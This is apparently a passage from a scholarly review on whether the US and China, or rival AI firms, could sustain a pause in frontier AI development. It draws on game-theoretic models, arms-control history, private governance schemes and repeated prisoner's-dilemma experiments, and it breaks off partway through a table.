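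Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer, and in Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause it cuts the risk of catastrophe by 32 per cent. Applying the same cut to the game's 10 per cent risk raises C from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile. The benefit disappears if verifying the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 per cent. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause can be sustained until month 31.8. By then, too little of the 36 months remains for a cheater to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule.

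All these dates fall well short of the five-year pause in Plan A. The window shrinks only because compute keeps growing, so in this model a treaty that also froze the stock of chips would keep the window from shrinking, but it would require both countries to give up much more.

### When the rivals are nearly equal

If the follower had as much compute as the leader but were still six months behind in capability, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring the follower would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and no pause could begin at the original price of monitoring. Halving that price would allow a pause, but Gan's formulas imply that it would last only about five months.

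If the two countries are also equal in capability, a cheater pulls ahead at once. How long a pause can last then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a lead worth six months of full-speed progress is enough, no pause can be sustained. If it takes 12 months' worth, a pause can last until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8, which is longer than in the main example.

This helps explain an apparent conflict with the history of nuclear arms control. War on the Rocks, a defence-policy publication, observes that some strategic arms agreements rested partly on parity and mutual vulnerability, and that a race for a lasting AI monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint. Nuclear powers could tolerate parity because a modest lead did not decide the contest between them. Parity makes an agreement on AI harder if a modest lead is enough to win.

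Unequal stakes also make a pause harder to sustain. When a race would give the leader 55 per cent of control instead of 50, the follower gains less from the pause and has more reason to cheat, and the last supportable month falls from 18.9 to 10.8. At 60 per cent it falls to 2.9. A small advantage for the stronger side can therefore do more damage than two months' delay in restarting, which is close to what realists would expect. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the follower gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, and finds that such a pact can sometimes enforce itself. When the rewards of leading are high, the pact's success depends on the size of the gap between the two states.

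### Limits that only one country adopts

A government could also restrain its own laboratories without any agreement. Gan simulates this case with a follower that keeps racing. When both countries race, the global chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent. A monthly ceiling on risk in the leading country raises this to 97 per cent, and a rule requiring its researchers to use older models raises it to 87 per cent. The ceiling cuts the risk from the leader's own programme from 75 to 65 per cent, and the older-model rule cuts it to 68 per cent. Global risk still rises because both rules slow the leader late in the process, when the systems are most dangerous, and the follower can then draw level with a less safe programme.

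Some unilateral measures do better. If the leader uses 5 per cent of its compute for capability research and 25 per cent for safety throughout, the global risk falls to 41 per cent. A 12-month pause by the leader alone reduces it to 29 per cent, almost as low as the 27 per cent from a 12-month pause by both. But the unilateral pause uses up the leader's whole lead, while a mutual pause can continue, reducing the risk to 7 per cent after 24 months.

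These figures assume that all danger ends once the first country completes the transition to systems that outperform top human experts, perhaps because it then stops the other country's programme. If the second country also completes the transition, the risk under the 24-month mutual pause is 79 per cent. Events after the pause may therefore matter more than whether both countries observe it.

### What the dates depend on

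Gan's study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and Gan derived and checked the algebra with the help of Anthropic's Claude. The formulas above are simple enough to check by hand, so the inputs are the bigger problem. The six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and the 75 per cent risk from full-speed development come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and the cost of monitoring is an assumption. Month 18.9 therefore illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast.

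The saved development costs matter a great deal. If racing costs a government no more than pausing, perhaps because private companies pay for development, R rises to 1.6 and T to 3.8, and the gain from a pause falls from 1.5 to 0.9. By the same formula, the pause would then need a response window of almost 27 months, more than twice what is available even on the first day.

The game also uses different risks from the simulation that produces the clock. Gan describes the game's figures of 10, 20 and 40 per cent as the stakes as governments perceive them, whereas the simulation gives a 2.3 per cent risk for a completed 36-month pause and 80 per cent for an immediate race. Greater danger helps an agreement only up to a point. With the simulated figures, the leader would at first rather wait than restart, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower.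 Safety research makes a race more survivable over time, and the pause becomes supportable in month 6.1, but only until month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk instead of 75, the threat is credible from the start, but the pause is worth so little that the governments stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.

The result also depends on what counts as a "decisive" lead. The game treats the follower as having won once it passes the leader's frozen position. But in the simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day, while the leader waits the full 36 months, still finishes second. Once ahead, it has nothing left to copy, and its own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's pace. The leader restarts on schedule and reaches the final level first, in month 39.6. How soon the follower passes the leader therefore matters only if a temporary lead is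 valuable in itself, for instance because a government could use it for a cyberattack. If only finishing first counts, this follower has much less reason to cheat, and the agreement is easier to keep than the headline date suggests.

Racing remains an equilibrium even after both governments have signed and paid. If one government expects the other to cheat at the start, racing gives it a payoff of 1.0, while pausing gives it about 0.73 because it has only a 32 per cent chance of discovering the breach in time. Gan shows that governments could sustain a pause under certain conditions, but they would also have to expect each other to keep it. The game covers a single round of decisions, so it omits the value of future dealings, which would favour cooperation, and false alarms, which would probably damage it.

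### The secrets that inspectors would see

In Gan's game, the only drawback of monitoring is the resources it uses. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider the risk that inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons will also learn how to attack it. In their model, one state can arm in secret and the other can respond by arming or going to war. The first state can admit inspectors, which makes cheating easier to detect but may also improve the other side's prospects in a conflict.

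An agreement needs monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating but does not reveal so much that the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the agreement. If the inspection needed to deter cheating would reveal that much, no level of inspection will satisfy both states.

Coe and Vaynman find that without this leakage, states can always make a deal, however tempting it is to cheat and however slow the response. If monitoring is perfect, a cheater gains no more than it would have gained with no agreement, and until one side cheats, both save the cost of an arms race. That would remove Gan's clock. The results differ because Coe and Vaynman treat the expense of monitoring as negligible and the secrets it exposes as the only obstacle, while Gan counts only the expense. A real agreement would involve both. As a rough illustration, if governments valued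 the secrets they lost as highly as the money they spent on monitoring, the total cost in Gan's example would double, and the pause could never begin.

Iraq in the 1990s shows how severe the problem can be. The United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up weapons of mass destruction, but it was also helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The Iraqi office that concealed weapons programmes also protected Saddam, so inspecting it thoroughly would have exposed his security arrangements. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which many American officials took as evidence that it was hiding weapons.

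The naval treaties between the world wars needed no inspectors, because spies could see a battleship under construction. Britain refused inspections of other kinds of forces, partly to hide how weak its own had become, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union found a compromise for intermediate-range missiles, in which sensors at a production site would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman report that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries. The trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending, and they chose the cases to test their theory. Still, the problem was clearly serious for the governments involved.

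Several features of frontier AI are unfavourable by this standard. A large data centre is easy to see from outside, but much of what matters is the work inside, which may look like ordinary commercial computing. The same building may hold customers' data, military projects and model weights that a rival could steal. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a related dilemma for any technology with civilian and military uses. States want to restrain military competition without restricting valuable civilian uses.

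*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that tools such as small satellites and AI can improve espionage as well as monitoring, so they do not always make arms control easier. In Gan's example, halving the price of inspections would extend the pause to month 31.8 only if the cheaper inspections exposed no more than the old ones. A neutral inspectorate that reported only whether a country had complied could in principle avoid this problem, but Coe and Vaynman add that both sides would have to trust it.

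### What rivals know about each other

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) show in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that better information can make a race more dangerous, although institutionalists generally expect it to reduce fear and worst-case planning. In their model, two states compete to build a powerful technology, and each can improve its chance of winning by cutting back on safety. The winner deploys the technology and, if it has neglected safety, may cause a disaster that harms both states.

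When the states know exactly how capable they both are, a wide gap leaves the laggard little chance of winning and lets the leader be careful. If the gap is narrow, a small cut in safety may decide the race, so both cut. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness, meaning how reliably a small lead in performance brings victory. In the main numerical example, where the rivals are very hostile, public knowledge of capabilities is safer up to a decisiveness of 6 and more dangerous beyond it. At that value, a state with a performance lead of 0.1, on a scale where giving up all safety adds 1, wins about 65 per cent of the time, and one with a lead of 0.5 wins 95 per cent of the time.

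Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. The United States learned from the launch of Sputnik in 1957 that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and it rushed to launch its own satellite four months later. In the missile race, Soviet leaders exaggerated their strength and the United States had no reliable way to check. It built up its own missiles and found in 1961 that it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented that race. They match only one historical case to each combination of information and gap, so the cases are a weak test of the theory they illustrate.

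They do not model an agreement, and this limits what follows for one. Proof that a rival has paused is different information from proof that it is close behind, and only the second encourages racing in their model. In practice, though, inspectors might supply both. A transparency agreement that came without any restraint on development could be harmful if the United States and China turned out to be nearly level and each believed that a small lead would be decisive. *The model therefore supports the institutionalist emphasis on information only with an important qualification.*

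### When a state would pause anyway

The models described so far assume that a government would rather advance if it could get away with it. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when this stops being true. In their model, two states each choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing to make development completely safe. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and more if the loser receives some of the benefits. Both states lose K in a catastrophe, and K can be far larger than 1.

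A state will keep a mutual pause, provided its rival does too, if

K ≥ (A/h)(1 − e^(−h/u))q − 1.

Here A is the winner's advantage (from 0 to 1), h is the 15 per cent risk, u is uncertainty about the technology, and q is the rival's chance of winning if both follow the same policy. Racing is more attractive when the winner's advantage is large compared with the risk, when cutting safety greatly improves the chance of winning, and when the rival would otherwise be likely to win.

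For equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty (A = 1, u = 0.1, q = 0.5), the threshold is about 1.6. Below it, both states race. Above a second threshold, about 8.9, a state would pause even if its rival were racing. Between the two, each state wants to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races. If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9.

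Inequality between the two states can also prevent a mutual pause. If the leader would win 88 per cent of races on equal terms, it pauses whatever its rival does once K exceeds about 1.4, but the laggard joins a mutual pause only once K reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Gan, by contrast, finds agreements harder between near equals, because there is less time to catch a cheater. In this model, the laggard races openly because it has little chance of winning otherwise.

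Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly believe losing control of AI would be very harmful, citing expert statements, opinion polls, the 2023 summit in Britain and the new AI safety institutes. This is weak evidence about K because none of it measures how governments weigh catastrophe against losing to a rival. Setting up an institute also does not require anyone to stop developing AI. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The model also assumes that a pause removes all risk and still lets one side win safely afterwards, which makes pausing look better than it would if safety research failed.

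### Which assumptions favour which account

If K is high enough that each state would pause whatever the other did, realists can fully explain a moratorium. Both governments would comply with a treaty, but they would have paused without one. At intermediate values, an institution could change behaviour by convincing each side that the other will pause, even if it punished no one. At low values, a promise is not enough, and the parties need monitoring and a credible response to violations, as in Gan's game. We therefore cannot tell from a government's statements about catastrophic risk whether it needs an agreement, unless we also know how it would act if its rival kept racing.

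Gan's main example favours institutionalists by assuming that findings are always true and public, that inspectors reveal no other secrets, and that governments care only about their own payoffs. Relaxing the last assumption by including the previous section's weight w on being ahead raises T to 3.2 + 2.6w. At the original cost of monitoring, a pause is then unsupportable from the first day if w exceeds about 0.28. Halving that cost raises the limit to about 1.3.

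Realists can find support in the first figure, since a fairly mild concern for relative gains is enough to rule out an expensive monitoring system. Institutionalists can find support in the second, since a cheaper system could sustain a pause between governments that care more about their lead than about their own absolute gains. Nobody has measured w for Washington or Beijing. The price of monitoring depends partly on engineering that governments could pay to improve before they negotiate.

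## Models of restraint between firms, with and without governments

In Gan's model, each government controls one AI programme and judges a pause by its effect on the country. But companies run most of the leading laboratories, and a company may fear a catastrophe only because it would end the company's profits. The economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia published two models of such companies in 2026. Neither model includes a government, so they indicate how much restraint firms could manage alone.

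### Two firms and a moving safety line

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when profit-maximising firms would slow AI research to a safe pace without government intervention. Each of two firms chooses a speed of development between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. If firms pause above that level, their existing systems stay risky until safety research catches up.

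A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace, moving along the safety line at speed g, their profits grow at g(α − β). Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to each firm's growth but also brings a risk of disaster. If the risk is smaller than the extra growth, both firms do better by racing, and pacing cannot last.

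The cutoff is higher, at (1 − g)α, for a firm with a small lead that expects its rival to race whatever happens. By slowing to the speed of safety research for a while, the leader avoids the danger but gives up that much growth. Its rival's progress harms the leader equally whether or not it slows down. If the risk exceeds the cutoff, the leader slows down even against a racing rival, so endless racing by both is no longer an equilibrium.

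With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Hazard of racing | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, but not lasting pacing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not endless racing |

The hazard here is a kind of average, the constant rate of disaster that would give racing from the safety line the same value as it has under the actual, changing risk. The unit of time is arbitrary. If one unit were ten years, the cutoffs would be 5 and 10 per cent a year. At 4 per cent a year, disaster would be more likely than not within 18 years, and both firms would still race. They accept this much risk because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that any concern for the wider harm would make pacing easier.

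The middle range matters most for the value of an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, in which one firm on the safety line is slightly ahead. Racing at once is worth 0.345 for each unit of the leader's present profit. Slowing until the rival catches up and then racing is worth 0.340, so the leader races. But if both firms paced after the rival caught up, the same slowdown would be worth about 0.370 by their formulas. Whether the leader slows down therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up.

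As in the model by Roussel and colleagues, an agreement could settle that expectation in the middle range, between 0.5 and 1, without punishing anyone. Below 0.5 the firms would not keep a promise to pace, and above 1 they would have little need of one.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. At g = 0.75 they fall to 0.25 and 0.5, so a constant hazard of 0.6, which allowed either outcome before, now rules out endless racing. Funding safety research could therefore change how firms compete as well as make their systems safer. But if the risk rises steadily with distance above the line, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as development. A leading firm that is already far above the line also prefers to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave it exposed to disaster in the meantime.

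Firms that cooperate may not choose the safe option. Fudenberg and Koh find that, for some combinations of patience, risk and profit, both firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. A pact that satisfied both firms could therefore still leave the public exposed to the risk.

### How long a firm can hide its progress

So far, each firm has seen the other's capability at every moment. Real companies develop models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, before a rival can see what a firm has built. A firm that races in secret builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival responds. If both then race, the rival cannot close that lead because they have the same top speed.

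Below the lower cutoff, no lag is short enough to sustain pacing. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. In between there is a longest tolerable lag, L\*, at which racing in secret is worth exactly as much as pacing. For a constant hazard λ above the safety line, with the same α, β, g and discount rate as before, their formula reduces to

1/a − (1/a − 1/b)e^(−aL\*) = 0.4,

where a = 1.5 + λ and b = 2 + λ. The left side is the value of cheating and 0.4 is the value of pacing. Solving it gives these illustrative lags:

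| Hazard | Longest lag that sustains pacing | If one unit of time is ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | About 11 months |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 2.7 years |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 6.1 years |
| 1 or more | Any | Any |

The conversion into years favours pacing because it assumes that profits grow by only 10 per cent a year when both firms race. If everything in the industry happened ten times as fast, the middle three lags would be about one, three and seven months. Firms generally need the quickest reporting where the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile.

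Fudenberg and Koh conclude that "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside a company and track its unreleased models, would shorten the lag, so a firm could benefit from admitting them if its rival also admitted them. This is the institutionalist argument about monitoring applied to companies, since the firms' interests stay the same and only the information changes. This version of the model makes the simplifying assumption that a system earns profits and creates danger only after its release. If an unreleased system could also cause a disaster, secret racing would be less attractive to the firm and more dangerous to everyone else.

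### When a rival may never stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to achieve. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to ask why firms might fail to stop even when all of them would prefer to.

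In this model, unlike the later one, a firm that stops can never restart, and the danger comes only from pushing the technology further, so it ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, competition goes no further than the point where the extra profit from advancing past a stopped rival no longer justifies the risk. A firm can stop there, knowing that its rival will notice and stop too.

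Even with perfect information, rivalry can lead a firm to develop the technology well beyond the level at which it would otherwise stop. In one example, two firms divide a market according to how advanced their technology is. If their market shares did not depend on their technology, they would stop at a level of about 1.0, where the hazard is 0.3. With moderate competition for market share, the more advanced firm stops between 1.9 and 3.5, and the hazard at 3.5 is 0.8.

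Slow detection can remove the limit, because the firm that stops first loses ground while its rival, unaware of the stop, keeps advancing and prolongs the danger. In the main numerical example, stopping together is worth 10 times current profit and racing forever only about 1.2 times. But if a firm needs more than 15 units of time on average to learn that its rival has stopped, neither gains by stopping first, and endless racing becomes self-enforcing. Both firms could still stop together if each expected the other to do so.

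However, this happens only if detection is extremely slow. In the example, disaster occurs after one unit of racing on average, so a delay of 15 units gives the rival only about a 6 per cent chance of noticing the stop in time. If each firm knows that the other is rational, even quite poor monitoring rules out endless racing.

Lack of trust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, perhaps because its leaders do not believe in the danger, and that a firm takes two units of time on average to notice that its rival has stopped. Under the formulas, both firms race forever if each puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9 per cent. Between 9 and 17 per cent, rational firms may either stop together or race forever. Above 17 per cent, stopping first becomes worthwhile if the rival would otherwise be likely to hold out. At 50 per cent, the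 chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4 per cent.

Faster monitoring does not always help. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case in which each firm thinks its rival has about an 8 per cent chance of being rational.

| Average time to notice that a rival has stopped | Result |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 units | Rational firms may stop together at once or race forever |
| About 0.56 to 2.3 units | Both firms always race forever |
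| Less than about 0.56 units | A firm may stop first, and a rational rival follows |

If a firm can quickly detect that its rival has stopped, it loses little by racing until then. Once that becomes more attractive than stopping together on trust, each firm waits for the other and neither stops. If detection is faster still, a firm can stop first at little risk, because a rational rival will follow before much harm is done. At this level of trust, even instant detection does not guarantee that two rational firms will stop, and the upper limit on the chance that they race forever falls only to about 30 per cent.

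These percentages are so low because the example makes stopping together worth more than eight times as much as racing, so a firm is willing to stop first even if there is only a small chance that its rival is reasonable. With instant detection, that chance has to be about 5 per cent for stopping first to be worthwhile. If firms discounted the future five times as heavily, it would have to be 16 per cent. These numbers are not estimates for real laboratories. The reversal matters more, since institutionalists usually expect better information to make cooperation easier. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, information about a rival's capability could be harmful. Here, partial improvements in monitoring create the danger by providing prompt proof that the rival has stopped.

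In the main version of the model, greater danger makes firms stop earlier. But if the danger persisted after development ended, a high, constant level of risk would prolong the race, because firms that expect to lose everything soon have little left to protect. Evidence that further progress was increasing the risk would restrain them.

Both papers are preprints, and both assume that the firms agree on how dangerous each level of technology is, though real companies may disagree. In the first model, a firm that puts the hazard at 0.3 will race, while one that puts it at 0.7 could pace. To the more worried firm, the other will look like the type that never stops. Shared evidence about risk could therefore build trust that monitoring conduct does not provide.

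### Private bodies between the firms

Firms could also create their own institution. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a voluntary body that arranges deals between firms, such as sharing data or computing power. It would charge a fee for each deal, set to match the extra danger the deal creates by speeding up development, and spend the money on safety research. A firm that avoided the fee by dealing directly with a partner would lose access to future deals. Because there are only a few large firms, each can expect to make many more deals with the others, so exclusion could cost far more than the fee.

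This is the repeated game again, with a private body organising the punishment. Kapelko acknowledges that the mechanism works only if the funded research improves safety without speeding up capabilities. Exclusion would also do little to a laboratory with enough data and computing power of its own, or with government backing.

Private rules of this kind are common in other industries. According to Abbott and Snidal's *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, companies, campaign groups and others have built their own institutions where treaties and intergovernmental bodies have failed to regulate international business adequately. Most of these institutions are private and rely on voluntary standards. Abbott and Snidal place them on a "governance triangle" according to the part that different actors play in running them. They had already used the triangle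 in their 2009 study of bodies that set regulatory standards, *The Governance Triangle*, whose subtitle refers to "the shadow of the state".

An AI pact run by companies would sit in one part of such a triangle, a treaty between governments in another, and a treaty that gave companies their own duties somewhere between them. The middle position is attractive because companies have the technical knowledge and governments have the legal power. But it also involves two sets of parties with different interests, and either can break the arrangement.

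### Negotiating abroad and at home

The standard account of how those interests interact is Putnam's (1988) *Diplomacy and domestic politics*. In the "two-level games" mentioned earlier, groups at home press the government for policies they want, and politicians build coalitions among them. Abroad, the government tries to satisfy those groups while limiting the harm from foreign developments. A leader also needs the consent of those at home whose support the deal requires. The paper calls this consent "ratification", whether it is given by vote or less formally.

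Putnam's main example is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus of 1 per cent of national output, Japan to new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth, and the United States to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. The governments carried out almost everything they had promised. In each country a powerful minority already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding, but could not get it adopted alone. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt pretended to agree to the stimulus reluctantly, although he privately favoured it.

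Putnam concludes that the three governments would very probably not have acted as they did, at least on that scale and at that time, without the agreement. He concedes that it is hard to establish what would have happened otherwise. Realists could say that the governments did only what some of their own members wanted. But if Putnam is right, an agreement can change a state's conduct without changing what anyone in it wants, by giving one side of a domestic argument the extra support it needs to prevail. The idea of a single national interest would then explain rather little about how a state behaves.

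An AI agreement might work the same way if officials or companies in both countries already favoured pacing but were losing the argument at home. It might also fail through what political scientists call involuntary defection, in which a government signs in good faith but cannot make its companies comply.

### What firms change in an agreement between states

One difference is that firms hold the information, so delays in discovering a breach add up. If a government needs two rounds to discover what its own firm is doing and the rival government needs one more to find out, the discount factor needed to sustain the agreement in the repeated game rises from 0.32 to 0.68.

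For institutionalists, this is a reason to place inspectors or evaluators inside companies, where they could serve both an agreement between firms and a treaty. Realists can reply that a government that benefits from its firms' progress may prefer not to ask. It could then truthfully deny knowing of a breach, and its rival would be no safer.

Firms also shape what their state wants. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American AI companies use rivalry with other countries to argue for lighter regulation, offer voluntary cooperation in return, and present themselves as essential to national security. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) adds that governments have their own reasons to listen, because whatever holds back their companies may also limit national power. It cites Susan Strange's later argument that on many crucial issues markets have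 become the masters of governments. Although Strange was also among the critics who thought regimes were easily upset, this argument is awkward for a realism in which states alone determine their interests.

Lobbying could change the discount factor needed by changing how a government values each outcome. If companies persuaded their government that advancing alone was worth 4.0 instead of 3.2, the discount factor needed when a breach takes one round to discover would rise from 0.32 to 0.5. If they instead convinced it that a race was worth only 0.7, not 1.0, the figure would fall to 0.28. Critics of pacing suspect that advice against racing could be self-interested too, since government limits on development might protect the firms already ahead.

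Unlike states, firms are also subject to a government that can punish them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists tools for controlling domestic AI projects, including mandatory safety policies, independent compliance monitors, central allocation of compute and limits on how many firms may operate. Penalties can deter cheating without repeated dealings. If a firm had the same payoffs as the governments in Gan's example, it would gain 0.7 from a round of undetected cheating, so an expected fine above 0.7 would deter it even if it cared nothing about the future. If inspectors caught only half of all breaches, the fine would have to exceed 1.4.

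Legal risk can substitute for physical danger in restraining firms. In the first model by Fudenberg and Koh, a disaster affects firms only by ending their profits, which a government could also do by closing them. Suppose the hazard of disaster is 0.3, which is too low for pacing. If a government would also close both laboratories at a rate of 0.3 whenever the leading one was above the safety line, the combined hazard would be 0.6, and pacing could become an equilibrium. To rule out endless racing, the government would have to close them at a rate above 0.7.

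This works best when both firms are in the same country. If one is abroad, its government has to make the same threat, and the problem of trust between states returns. A government that restrains only its own laboratories may make matters worse, as Gan found with two of the domestic limits in the race simulation. Institutionalists would say domestic law makes a government's promise more believable, because the government would have to change or ignore its own rules in public to break it. Realists would expect the government to do that once the rivalry made restraint too great a disadvantage.

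### When a firm's breach looks like its state's

A rival government may not be able to tell whether a company acted alone. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that surpassed human players at Go. They treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. The United States government has since given them more reason to do so by awarding military AI contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If one of these companies secretly carried out a forbidden training run, Beijing might well conclude that Washington had ordered it.

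The repeated game can show how much such a mistake would cost. Take Gan's payoffs, C = 2.5, T = 3.2 and R = 1.0, and a discount factor of 0.9. If both governments keep the agreement and no firm ever breaks it, each receives 2.5 a round, worth 25 in total. Now suppose that in every round there is a 10 per cent chance that some firm's breach ends the agreement, after which both countries race forever. The payoff in the round of the breach itself stays at 2.5. If V is the value of the agreement, then

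V = 2.5 + 0.9 × (0.9V + 0.1 × 10),

where 10 is the value of racing forever. Solving this gives V of about 17.9.

| Course of events | Value to each government, or to the one that cheats |
|---|---|
| Agreement with no breaches by firms | 25.0 |
| Agreement with a 10 per cent chance per round that a firm's breach ends it | 17.9 |
| Deliberate cheating by the government, discovered after one round | 12.2 |
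| Racing from the start | 10.0 |

The arithmetic is illustrative, and nobody has measured the 10 per cent chance. The agreement survives because a government still does better by keeping it than by cheating, but the gain over racing falls by about half, from 15 to 7.9. A government would prefer to cheat only if the chance of a firm's breach reached about 65 per cent a round.

The agreement is less robust when deliberate cheating takes longer to discover. A 10 per cent chance of collapse affects the decision to cheat in the same way as greater impatience, lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9). If firms committed no breaches, the agreement could survive even if governments took ten rounds to discover deliberate cheating, but breaches by firms reduce that limit to five rounds.

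Institutionalists would say that a well-designed regime could recover part of the lost value. If investigators could cut the chance of collapse from 10 to 2 per cent by showing convincingly that companies had committed most breaches on their own, the agreement would be worth about 22.7. Suspending the agreement for two rounds after any breach, instead of ending it, would raise its value to about 22.8 and still deter deliberate cheating that was discovered after one round. Either change could benefit both governments greatly without changing their preferences.

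Realists would doubt that a frightened government would accept the investigators' findings, especially when the accused company also worked for the other side's military. They would also point out that the calculation leaves out relative gains. If each government gave full weight to its lead over the other (w = 1 in the earlier examples), the 10 per cent chance would cut the longest tolerable delay in discovering a deliberate breach from three rounds to one.

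Leniency towards firms also gives governments an excuse. A state could order a secret training run, blame the company and promise to punish it. With the payoffs above and no accidental breaches, the state would gain from this only if the excuse worked about 95 per cent of the time, because a patient government would lose so much if the agreement collapsed. This reasoning would not apply to a single run that could produce a decisive lead, because the government might no longer need the excuse by the time anyone demanded an explanation.

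## Experiments and simulated negotiations

Formal models often allow both cooperation and racing, so they cannot show which one people would choose. Experimenters can test this by giving one group of players a longer game or better information than another.

### A longer future

In the usual design, two anonymous players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect in a prisoner's dilemma. After each round, a computer ends the match with a fixed probability, so the chance of another round acts as the discount factor. The players then start new matches with other partners. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 participants from 15 papers in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, the manuscript of a survey published in a journal in 2018. They estimated how many players would cooperate in the first round of a match with payoffs roughly similar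 to those in Gan's model.

| Chance of another round | First match | Seventh match | Fifteenth match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 per cent | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50 per cent | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5 per cent | 62% | 69% | 81% |

In experiments, experienced players respond strongly to the prospect of future dealings, as institutionalists expect, but beginners respond much less. Governments negotiating an AI pause would be closer to the beginners, and they might never get a second attempt in which to use what they learned.

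Applying the same regressions to Gan's exact payoffs, with a 90 per cent chance of another round, gives predicted cooperation rates of 64 per cent in the first match and 84 per cent in the fifteenth. A pause works only if both sides hold back. If they choose independently, a rate of 64 per cent means both sides start by cooperating in only about 41 per cent of pairs.

The estimates are much lower if each player gives full weight to being ahead (w = 1 in the earlier examples). Cooperation is then 40 per cent in the first match and 37 per cent in the fifteenth, so experience no longer increases it. The repeated-game threshold for such players is 0.69, so a discount factor of 0.9 should be enough to sustain an agreement, yet most would still defect. The calculation is only illustrative, because it treats a concern for relative gains as if it were money, but it suggests that this concern could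 make cooperation uncommon well before it is strong enough to make cooperation impossible.

The threshold partly predicted cooperation in the pooled experiments. By the seventh match, 49 per cent of players cooperated in the first round where theory allowed lasting cooperation, compared with 14 per cent where it did not. Cooperation also varied widely among treatments that met the threshold. In one, 86 per cent of players cooperated, while in another almost nobody did, because a player who cooperated with a defector lost eight times as much as mutual cooperation would have gained.

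That loss corresponds to S, the payoff for holding back alone, which does not appear in the threshold formula. Dal Bó and Fréchette attribute the effect of S to players' uncertainty about what their partner will do. An AI agreement might therefore attract more cooperation if it limited the damage to a party that complied while its rival cheated, for instance by letting that party keep its research teams and data centres ready to restart.

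A known end date can also weaken cooperation. In one experiment described in the survey, players cooperated more when the end was uncertain than when they knew the number of rounds, even though the expected length was the same. A later experiment did not find that players gave more to a shared fund when the end was uncertain, but cooperation typically collapses near the end of a match whose length everyone knows. Cooperation may therefore be at risk in a pause with a fixed restart date, such as Plan A, or when any government believes the next advance will settle the contest.

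### Seeing what the other side does

In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) varied the information that players received but kept their expected payoffs the same. They recruited 206 participants at New York University and gave each match a 90 per cent chance of continuing after every round. Some players saw their partner's actual choice, while others saw a signal that was wrong 10 per cent of the time. This signal was either shared with the partner or known only to the player who received it. The table gives cooperation rates for the last four matches of each session.

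| Information about the partner | Participants | First round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 66 | 65% | 46% |
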